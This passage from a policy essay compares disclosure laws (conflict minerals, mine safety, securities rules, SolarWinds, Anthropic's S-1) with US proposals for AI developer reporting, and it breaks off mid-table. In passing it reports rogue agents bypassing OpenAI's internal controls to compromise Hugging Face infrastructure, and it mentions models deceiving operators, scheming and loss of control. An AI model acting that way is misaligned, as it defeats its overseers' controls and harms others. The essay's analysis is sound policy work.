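The share of companies in Maciá's high-risk group rose from 7.0% to 36.9% over the three years, but supply chains did not necessarily get worse. Almost all of these companies had previously reported that they were uncertain, and Maciá saw no sign in the filings she read by hand that companies had added suppliers linked to the conflict. The duty to inquire had made them learn more about their existing suppliers. A regulator that judged the law by the number of clean reports would have wrongly counted this as a failure. It would make the same mistake with AI developers that found more dangers because they tested more thoroughly.

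### Mine safety: old figures in a new place

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires companies that report to the SEC and operate US mines to include their safety records in their regular financial reports. LegalFix's *§ 78m–2. Reporting requirements regarding coal or other mine safety* lists the figures they must give for each mine, including the number of citations for violations that could contribute significantly to a hazard. US companies must also announce within four business days any "imminent danger order", one of the most serious findings an inspector can make.

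The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal inspectorate, had published all of this information on inspections, violations and injuries in an online database since 2000. Any change in the mines would therefore have to come from putting the figures where investors would see them.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines. It used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first to remove trends common to all mines. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at the SEC-registered companies' mines, relative to the others.

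In coal mines, where the researchers had reliable production data, they found that greater safety reduced how much workers produced per hour. Their abstract puts the fall in labour productivity at about 0.9%, while the body of the paper says that the fall raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. These are different quantities, so it is less certain how large the fall was than that it happened. The team published a revised version in 2017 as *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, and its abstract reports the same three effects without figures.

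Public anger after the disaster may have fallen harder on large listed companies, which could also explain the difference between the two groups of mines. Christensen and colleagues tested this explanation and found that the two groups had followed similar trends from 2000 to mid-2010. The groups also did not respond differently to a 2006 safety law covering all mines, which Congress passed after similar accidents. The researchers found no increase in the citations that companies did not have to report, which suggests that inspectors did not start downgrading violations to spare companies a public filing. Mine operators supply their own injury figures, so some of the fall in injuries could reflect underreporting, but government inspectors write the citations, and those fell too.

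Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% around announcements of imminent danger orders. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary of the research, reports that mutual funds' holdings fell more than twice as much when an order appeared in an SEC filing as when it appeared only on the inspectorate's website. The decline was steepest among funds committed to socially responsible investment.

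### Permission to report doing nothing

Two supply-chain laws require even less than the minerals rule. The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 covers retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have more than $100 million in annual worldwide receipts. They must publish to what extent, "if any", they verify their supply chains for slavery and trafficking, audit suppliers, require suppliers to certify their materials, hold staff and contractors to account, and train employees. A company that does none of these things can comply by saying so on its website. The Act's only remedy is a court order to publish, which the state's attorney general can seek.

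Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 covers companies with a yearly turnover of at least £36 million that do business in the country. Each must publish an annual statement, which its board approves and a director signs. In it, the company may describe the steps it took against slavery in its business and supply chains, or say that it took none.

Both laws require disclosure but not inquiry, so a company can comply with either without asking its suppliers any questions. Their drafters relied on embarrassment, since few companies would want to admit publicly that they had done nothing about slavery.

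There is some evidence that this worked in California. Guoman She (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure*, found that companies covered by the Act increased their due diligence and that their suppliers' human rights performance improved. The effects were stronger where campaign groups and socially conscious shareholders put more pressure on a company. The law may therefore have depended on outsiders to apply pressure that it did not apply itself.

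The UK's experience is less encouraging. In 2019, an independent government-commissioned review led by the MP Frank Field reported an estimate that 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. It recommended stronger enforcement and removing companies' option to report that they had taken no steps. A company that expects no penalty can avoid the embarrassment by publishing nothing, and readers can identify it only if they first work out which companies the law covers.

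### The EU's duty to act

The European Union took the opposite approach in its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, which requires large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and supply chains, and to take appropriate measures to prevent or end it. A company that does nothing breaches this duty, even if it reports its inaction accurately. The directive describes its main duties as obligations of means, so a company that takes appropriate measures complies even if harm still occurs.

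This makes it a duty of inquiry with a duty to respond attached, which the US minerals rule lacks.

EU lawmakers postponed the directive's first deadlines in 2025, and in 2026 they adopted amendments that limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. Companies now have until July 2029 to comply. The amendments also removed the common EU rules on when victims can sue, leaving that question to national law, and capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover. Until companies have to comply, nobody can measure whether a duty to act achieves more than a duty to report.

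### Why the mine-safety duty worked better

The laws differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove which feature mattered, but the mine-safety duty had several advantages that the minerals rule lacked.

Inspectors were already collecting standard data on mine safety. They visit underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, and record violations in the same categories everywhere, so an investor can compare companies' citations. Under the minerals rule, by contrast, each company describes its search in its own words. Schwartz found that companies put the same activity under different headings, which made the filings tedious to read and difficult to compare.

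Investors and mining companies could also act on the mine-safety figures immediately. A fund manager can sell shares in a company with dangerous mines, and the company can make the mines safer. An electronics maker has a harder time keeping money from a Congolese militia, because it must work through layers of suppliers and a smelter, and the militia can tax something else.

Finally, if a mining company left citations out of its report, anyone could find them in the inspectorate's database on the government's website. Under the minerals rule, there is no independent record of who uses the metals or where they came from.

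An AI developer is closer to the mining company in its control over the harm, because it can retrain a model, add safeguards or delay a release without asking a chain of suppliers. It is closer to the electronics maker in the other two respects, since developers largely choose their own tests and no public inspectorate counts the failures. A law that only required developers to move their existing accounts of their tests into a more prominent document would therefore lack much of what made the mine-safety figures useful.

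Maciá draws a different lesson from the minerals filings. She argues that such laws should require companies to report their procedures rather than results they can barely establish. Companies know their procedures well and can describe them more cheaply and precisely than the origin of their metals. She also favours limiting such laws to the companies with the greatest potential for harm and having expert organisations help interpret the reports, as the Responsible Sourcing Network did with its scores.

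## Securities disclosure: material risks, executives' signatures and statements of opinion

The mine-safety duty required disclosure in the SEC filings that investors already read. The rest of US securities law also relies mostly on disclosure. A company may sell shares in a failing business, or one with poor defences against hackers, as long as it tells investors what they would want to know. Its executives sign statements about what they know and how they checked it, and courts have worked out when an honest opinion can mislead. An AI reporting law could borrow each of these parts, though Congress designed them for investors.

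### What matters to an investor

The Supreme Court treats a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it told courts to assess an uncertain event by considering both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. A small chance of a ruinous accident can therefore be material, and a loss that would bankrupt a start-up may be immaterial to a company as large as Alphabet.

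Annual reports contain a "risk factors" section, which describes the material risks of investing in the company. But a company doesn't have to publish every material fact as soon as it learns it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI incidents and company filings, explains that the law treats silence more leniently than half-truths. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, private investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, even if SEC rules required the information. The SEC can still enforce the disclosure requirement.

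A company takes a greater legal risk if it describes something as a possibility after it has happened. The SEC settled charges of this kind with Facebook, Pearson (a publisher) and Altaba (formerly Yahoo). A listed AI developer might face the same charge if it wrote that its models "could" deceive their operators when its testers had already seen them do so. Appeals courts disagree about how far this liability extends, and the Supreme Court has left the question open.

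### Cybersecurity: a yearly description and a four-day report

Under rules the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must describe each year its processes, if it has any, for identifying and managing material cybersecurity risks. It must also say whether it uses outside assessors and how its board and managers oversee the work. A company with weak processes can comply by describing them accurately, and nobody has to certify that the processes would stop an attack.

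The company must also report a cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K, the form for urgent news, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The deadline runs from that decision because a company that has just discovered a break-in rarely knows how serious it is. The SEC requires the company to decide without unreasonable delay. The report covers the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. The US Attorney General can postpone publication if it would endanger national security or public safety.

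Some researchers have proposed that companies report AI incidents on the same form. The existing rule covers few AI incidents because it counts only those that endanger the company's own systems or data. According to an explainer on US disclosure law by the news outlet CNA, OpenAI said in July 2026 that rogue agents had bypassed its internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Under the SEC's definition, a listed company in Hugging Face's position would have had a cybersecurity incident, but a listed company in OpenAI's position would have had one only if the episode also endangered its own systems or data. Either company would have had to report the incident only if it was material to that company's investors.

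### Promises about the future

Securities law gives more protection to plans and forecasts, such as "We will test every new model", than to statements about the past, such as "We tested this model for help with biological weapons". Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot win a lawsuit over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings about what could prove it wrong. They also lose if they cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false.

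This safe harbour has gaps that matter for AI developers. It does not apply to initial public offerings, in which a company first sells its shares to the public, and it does not bind the SEC. It also does not protect false statements about current practice that appear in a company's plans. For example, if a developer has no second team but writes that it "will continue" to have one review every test, the safe harbour does not protect the false claim that such reviews already take place.

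An AI reporting law could similarly hold developers fully liable for what they say about tests they have run, but liable for a forecast of a model's behaviour only if they did not believe it. Developers could then publish forecasts without guaranteeing them.

### What executives sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must each sign a certification with every annual and quarterly report. The SEC chose not to require these certifications for Form SD.

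Each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact and fairly presents the company's finances. If an employee in a subsidiary has forged invoices and hidden them well, the accounts are wrong but the officer's certificate can still be true. Officers also sign a separate certificate under section 906 of the same Act. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not comply faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false certification is wilful.

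A certificate limited to what the officer knows could reward officers for not finding out about problems, as the SEC recognized when it considered a knowledge test for conflict minerals. Section 302 therefore makes officers certify a process as well, which they could not honestly do if they had arranged not to hear bad news. They accept responsibility for the company's controls, state that they designed the controls to bring material information to their attention, and report their conclusions on how well the controls work. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by people with a significant role in them.

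Section 404 also requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting (the procedures meant to keep the accounts reliable) once a year and state whether it is effective. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls are effective. Management cannot call them effective if it has found a material weakness, which is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error getting into the accounts unnoticed.

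Unlike the conflict minerals audit, section 404 requires a judgment on quality, so management's conclusion that its controls are effective is wrong if the procedures were not good enough. Even effective controls give only reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable, which means a high but not absolute level of confidence, and a clever fraud can still defeat them.

A legislator could adapt either section for AI testing. A certificate modelled on section 302 might read: "I have reviewed this report. To my knowledge, it does not mislead by leaving out any test result, and I have evaluated the procedures that bring such results to me." An officer could honestly sign this even if the model later helped someone make a weapon. A certificate modelled on section 404 might read: "Our procedures for finding dangerous capabilities were effective at the end of the year." An officer would find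 this much harder to sign with confidence. Managers who assess financial controls can use established frameworks, and accounting standards define correct accounts. AI developers have no comparable agreement on how much testing is enough.

### When a sincere opinion misleads

In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court decided when investors can hold a company liable for an opinion. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had offered shares to the public. It wrote in its registration statement, which a company must file before such a sale, that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued too.

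The funds relied on section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for material falsehoods and misleading omissions in a registration statement, even innocent ones. Directors and other individuals covered by the section, but not the company itself, can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the document's contents.

An appeals court had ruled that the funds needed to show only that Omnicare's opinion was wrong. The Supreme Court disagreed, because someone who states an opinion allows that it may be wrong. For example, a chief executive makes a false statement if she says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market when a rival has just overtaken them. But if she says she believes they have the highest resolution, and she does believe it, her statement is true even though her belief is mistaken.

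A statement of opinion can still be false if the speaker does not hold the opinion, or if it includes a false statement of fact. For example, the executive's statement would be false if she said she believes her televisions are the sharpest "because we use a patented technology" and the company uses no such technology.

The part of the ruling that matters most for safety testing concerns facts a company leaves out. Investors expect an opinion in a formal document to have some basis. The Court gave the example "We believe our conduct is lawful." A company that wrote this without consulting a lawyer could mislead investors, who would expect it to have made some meaningful legal inquiry. So could a company that wrote it after its lawyers had advised the opposite, or while knowing that the federal government disagreed.

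Companies do not have to mention every doubt when they state an opinion. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer questioned it, the company could omit the junior lawyer's doubt, even if that lawyer later proved right. The Court also told judges to read an opinion together with the hedges around it and the customs of the industry. A more specific opinion implies a more thorough inquiry. An executive who says she believes there are 1.3 million televisions in her warehouse has presumably had someone count them, which she may not have done if she says only that she believes she has enough to meet demand.

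Omnicare objected that judging the basis for an opinion would be hopelessly vague and expose companies to enormous claims. The Court replied that an investor must identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge whose omission made the opinion misleading, which it called "no small task". Complaining that the company failed to explain itself is not enough. In a separate opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia would have required proof that the company meant to deceive. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone.

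### "We believe the model is safe to release"

Suppose a developer puts this sentence in a registration statement. The table applies the Court's reasoning to facts the developer might have left out. Another reader could weigh some of these facts differently.

| What the developer left out | Is the opinion misleading? | Comparable point in *Omnicare* |
|---|---|---|
| It never tested the released version for help with biological weapons | Probably | The company that consulted no lawyer |
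| The head of its safety team advised against release | Probably | The company that ignored its lawyers' advice |
| A government testing institute told it that the safeguards were inadequate | Probably, but see below | The company that knew the government disagreed |
| Six senior testers approved the release and a junior one objected | Probably not | The junior lawyer |
| It asked each of its 300 questions only once, in plain wording | Depends on industry custom and the surrounding text | The instruction to read opinions in context |
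| A month after release, users found a new way round the safeguards | No | An opinion that turns out wrong |

Later courts have been cautious about holding companies liable for not disclosing a regulator's doubts. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), investors sued drug makers that had expressed optimism about a drug's approval without revealing that the Food and Drug Administration had questioned the design of their trials. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims. It reasoned that the regulator's comments did not contradict the companies' optimism, and that sophisticated investors would know that regulators and drug makers discuss such concerns.

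The test that asks 300 questions once each is the hardest case, because under *Omnicare* judges look to the industry's customs, and the AI industry has few settled ones. If most developers ask each question only once, a reasonable investor may expect nothing better, and a court can accept a poor method because it is common.

The developer can largely avoid the problem by describing its inquiry: "We believe the model is safe to release. We asked 300 questions about biological weapons, once each, and did not try other wordings." The opinion may still be wrong, but readers can see its basis. The ruling does not impose a general duty to describe tests, and a developer that offers no opinion on safety does not incur this kind of liability. Lawmakers who want developers to describe their tests would have to require it explicitly.

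### SolarWinds: liability for describing what you do

Developers publish most of their claims about testing in system cards and frontier AI frameworks on their websites, rather than in securities filings. The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a Texas software company, shows how securities law can apply to such documents.

In December 2020 SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had inserted a vulnerability into Orion, its network management software. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Timothy Brown, its head of information security, alleging that they had misled investors about its defences. On 18 July 2024 a federal judge in New York, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the claims. Downes, Friedlander and Prager (2024) describe the ruling in detail in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*.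 Their law firm had written a brief for business groups in support of SolarWinds' motion.

The surviving claims concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described its password policy and strict limits on employees' access to its network. The SEC alleged that the company gave employees administrative access almost indiscriminately, and that a researcher had warned it that the password to one of its servers, "solarwinds123", was public. The judge wrote that, on the facts alleged, the company ["fell way short of even basic requirements"] of cybersecurity, as quoted in The Stack's *Court sustains fraud charges against SolarWinds CISO over materially misleading security statement*. SolarWinds argued that it had written the statement for customers, but the judge held that false statements on a public website can support a claim of securities fraud.

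He dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts that praised the company's security, because the praise was too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. He also found the company's risk factors adequate because they described the dangers of a cyberattack in stark terms, and he noted that very specific warnings might help attackers. He judged the company's disclosures by what it knew at the time. These included its first reports on the attack, which it filed within days of learning of it.

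The SEC had also tried to treat weak passwords as a failure of internal accounting controls. The judge held that the law on those controls covers only financial accounting. He wrote that the SEC's reading would let the agency regulate the choice of padlocks for storage sheds. His reasoning would also keep the SEC from using that law to police how an AI developer tests its models. A separate rule requires companies to have procedures that bring reportable information to the managers who decide on disclosure. The judge dismissed the SEC's claim under this rule because two misclassified incidents did not show that the company's procedures were deficient.

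No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. When deciding whether the case could proceed, the judge had assumed the SEC's allegations were true. In July 2025 the two sides told him they had reached a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On 20 November 2025 the SEC instead dropped the case permanently. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC cited only its discretion and said the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Later courts can cite the 2024 ruling but are not bound by it.

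For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the Security Statement would be a framework promising that a second team will carry out a review before every release, when managers know that staff routinely skip it. A sentence such as "safety is at the heart of everything we do" carries little risk of liability, because no investor could reasonably rely on it. Securities law thus gives developers a reason to stay vague when nothing obliges them to be specific, and their frameworks already contain plenty of vague wording. An AI law that prescribes the contents of a framework can prevent this by requiring specific statements.

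### Anthropic's offering document

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for an initial public offering on 26 October 2026. Its S-1, the usual form of registration statement, is 335 pages long. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an IPO expert who says long lists of risks are common.

In its S-1 risk factors, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase that Nolan (2026) highlights in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Anthropic states that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict, and that people may get round the safeguards or switch them off by accident.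 Anthropic also warns that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, CBS News reports.

These sentences are close to the kind of hedge that courts should consider under *Omnicare*. An investor who has read that release decisions are judgement calls cannot easily claim to have received a guarantee. But the warnings would not excuse Anthropic if it left out facts that contradicted its account of how it makes those decisions. Section 11 would apply to the document as it stands when it takes legal effect. The safe harbour for forward-looking statements would not apply, because this is an initial offering.

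Anthropic describes some dangers as having already occurred. NDTV Profit reports that the filing covers a Chinese state-sponsored group's attempt, detected by Anthropic in September 2025, to use the company's coding tool against roughly 30 targets. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that Anthropic also cites recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what can go wrong when AI systems act autonomously.

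Critics still found the filing too mild. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated failures to control its models mostly as ordinary business problems, and played down how much it would pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the document contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Chakravorti's complaint is really about securities law, which does not require one.

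### What companies' filings say about AI

Two large studies have examined AI risks in company filings. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

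The researchers then read the AI-related risk sentences of 50 companies, including the ten largest listed US technology companies, and sorted them by type. Companies wrote most about legal risks, such as new regulation, and about competition. Many also mentioned criminals misusing AI, but none of the 50 disclosed a risk from dangerous capabilities of AI systems. Much of the language was generic. The sample is small and predates the strongest current models. However, it includes Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop advanced AI.

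Allmendinger and colleagues asked more directly whether the company behind an AI system that harmed someone had ever warned of that kind of harm. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases. In 6,771 of them, no company registered with the SEC had provided or deployed the system, so there were no filings to compare. They excluded another 329 because the companies lacked suitable filings from before or after the incident. The remaining 1,901 are the incidents in the study's full title.

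The researchers used Anthropic's language models to sort the incidents and the passages in the filings into 24 types of risk. In the samples they checked, human coders mostly agreed with the models' sorting. The researchers counted an incident as disclosed if a company involved mentioned that type of risk before the incident or by its next regular filing. By this measure, half of the incidents went undisclosed.

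Coverage varied greatly by the kind of harm. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, which include errors, false answers and security flaws. They covered the risk types of only 4 of 169 incidents (2%) involving what the researchers call social system harms, which are disinformation and surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

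The gap also appears within Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so it does not depend on a few companies that disclose more than the rest. Its size depends partly on the risk categories. When the researchers used seven broad types of risk instead of 24, the share of social system harms covered rose to 42%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as a warning about damage to the news. The 67% probably overstates coverage too, because in a sample of incidents that the filings covered, almost half of the matches rested on a general sentence such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed."

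Companies' public disclosures also had little connection to their own incidents. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. When they began to disclose a new type of AI risk, they had suffered an incident of that type in the previous year only 6% of the time. Most started after the release of ChatGPT, whether or not they had had an incident. A new warning in a filing is therefore weak evidence that the company has found anything in its own tests.

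The study cannot show that any company broke the law by leaving a risk out. Some undisclosed harms may have cost the companies nothing, while others may have caused losses that the companies should have disclosed. The study also provides little evidence about developers that were not yet listed. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, but there were no filings to compare them with.

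### Whose losses count

Suppose a listed developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue and a model with a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage to other people. The law would make the developer pay $500 million of that. Its investors face a remote loss equal to 1% of a year's revenue, which they might reasonably ignore. The people who would bear the other $9.5 billion might not ignore the risk, but the test of materiality does not count their losses.

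Harm to others can become material when it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost customers for the company. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this explains their results. People can sue a company that violates their privacy, but nobody in particular can sue over a less reliable supply of news. They suggest that public authorities could make more of these harms material by imposing fines for them. The fines would have to be large. A $1 million penalty would be about 0.006% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026, whereas the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices.

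Test results are even less likely than incidents to reach investors. According to CNA's explainer, a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers. If three of the 300 answers about biological weapons were useful to an attacker, the developer might fix the problem in a week at trivial cost and never mention it to shareholders. An official responsible for preventing biological attacks would want to know how the answers got through and whether other developers' models had the same weakness. An AI law that requires developers to report "material" test results therefore has to define "material" by what matters to a specified reader other than the investor.

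## US proposals that asked for less than inquiry and for more than disclosure

The first US reporting duty written for AI developers required them to report to the government rather than to investors. In Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to collect developers' test results, though developers did not have to run any tests. Over the next two years, state and federal legislators wrote bills that would have required much more. Two of them would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed too great a risk. The laws that have been enacted require more than the order did but less than those two bills would have.

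### Report whatever tests you ran

The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information from companies to check whether US industry can support the national defence. On 26 January 2024 Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers of the largest models. In September it proposed a rule that would require regular reports (Federal Register, 2024).

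The proposal would have required a company to notify Commerce every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had the same duty. Commerce would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. These would have covered the company's security measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the model performed in red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

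The Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The proposal imposed no duty of inquiry, so a company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons could truthfully reply that it had no results. Commerce could ask follow-up questions, but the proposal did not let it order a test.

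A developer that tested thoroughly would therefore have had more bad results to report than one that barely tested. The SEC saw the same fault in a knowledge test for conflict minerals. But developers had less incentive to avoid testing here, because a bad result triggered no further duties and Commerce had to keep the answers confidential.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge, said the information would be "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the rule set no such standards. Complying would have taken companies little time. The agency expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, less than a quarter of the time the chip maker TriQuint expected its first year of conflict minerals research to take.

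In November 2024, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, as a proposal. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never adopted the rule. Congress had not written the duty into law, so a new president could end it without Congress. The survey answers are confidential, so there is no public evidence of whether reporting changed what developers did.

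### SB 1047: from assurance to care

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass-casualty attacks with biological weapons. Wiener and his colleagues changed its central standard twice in seven months.

In the first version, a developer could escape most of the bill's duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. This was plainly a certification of safety, and it required developers to prove a negative, which the SEC had decided not to require of manufacturers.

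By the summer, the bill instead required each developer to write a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have needed an auditor's level of confidence in a prediction about their models, without agreed standards like those auditors use.

In August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the standard courts apply in negligence cases, and dropped the perjury penalty. The new standard concerned how a developer behaved rather than how sure it was of its conclusion. A developer that tested as well as a competent peer would have, and still missed a danger, could have met it.

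But the final bill still set a standard for results, barring developers from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers therefore had to take the position that the risk was acceptable when they released a model, which is one of the heaviest duties on the ladder.

The bill's compliance statement was milder. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed a statement to the state's attorney general each year. The statement had to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and explain how the officer had verified compliance. An officer with serious doubts could have signed honestly by describing them. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly has executives certify what they know and how they checked it.

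From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have helped set the auditing standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 53* (2025). The auditor would have checked compliance with the earlier bill's requirements, including reasonable care, which is a broader task than the process audit under the conflict minerals rule.

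Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical study of what AI systems can do.

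Newsom did not argue that developers cannot honestly vouch for their models, so his veto is weak evidence that he would have rejected any law that judges results. However, SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not set a limit on risk.

### New York's bar on release

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The act's original text prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention.

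According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, developers had to test for such a risk before release. They also had to consider whether someone could use the model to build another that would increase the risk. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The act did not define how much risk is unreasonable.

This omission makes it hard to tell how demanding the act is. Suppose a developer tests its model carefully and finds nothing, but a month after release a user gets round the safeguards and causes a disaster. If a court judged the risk by what a careful developer could have known on release day, the developer would have complied, and the prohibition would work much like a duty of inquiry. If the court judged the risk as it really was, the developer would have broken the law despite its careful testing. Judges and juries who know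 about the disaster may also find it hard to believe that the risk ever looked reasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it before it took effect. Her office announced that the maximum penalties would fall to $1 million and $3 million.

### A federal test with no pass mark

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, to hand over a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

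The department would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and scheming, in which a model deceives its operators. It also covers a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", which no capability evaluation measures. Testers would have to try to defeat a model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those real attackers might use. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks.

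S. 2938 does not set a standard that a model must pass. A developer that cooperates may release its model even if the department's report is alarming, and the bill does not say that testing must finish before release. The developer also does not have to publish anything or state that its model is safe. The government conducts the inquiry, and the developer only has to give it access. The bill is far more intrusive than the Commerce proposal, but it does not require developers to vouch for the safety of their models any more than that proposal does.

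The bill could lead to certification later, because it would require the Secretary of Energy to recommend "certification procedures, licensing requirements" and other forms of oversight to Congress within 360 days of enactment. The department would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization.

Chemical Facility Security News, a blog on security regulation, argues in its *Review* (2025) that the bill gives the department no formal oversight powers, but that its information requirements, backed by penalties, amount to "a de facto regulatory scheme". It also notes that the bill provides no new money, a serious gap for a programme that would need testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers. The bill tracker LegisLetter (*S. 2938*) showed no action after the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress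 ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Unknown risks and known ones

The main objection to outcome standards is that developers cannot honestly attest to something that no test can show. Even 300 harmless answers cannot rule out rare failures. An executive required to swear that a model cannot help cause a mass-casualty attack must either refuse, which keeps a possibly harmless model off the market, or sign a statement the evidence does not support. Executives who understand the limits of testing would be the most reluctant to sign, so the requirement could favour careless developers.

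This objection is strong against the first version of SB 1047 and weaker against the last. Doctors and engineers have to take reasonable care in uncertain conditions, and courts can judge whether they did without requiring proof that nothing could go wrong. Courts have fewer settled customs by which to judge AI developers, so a standard of care is harder to apply to them, but developers could still honestly accept one.

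The opposite objection is that a developer can release a model it knows to be dangerous if the law never judges test results. Suppose 12 of the 300 answers would help someone build a biological weapon, and the developer wants to release the model without fixing the problem. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 40,000 such answers. The proposals would have treated this developer very differently.

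| Proposal | What the developer would have to do | Could it release the model? |
|---|---|---|
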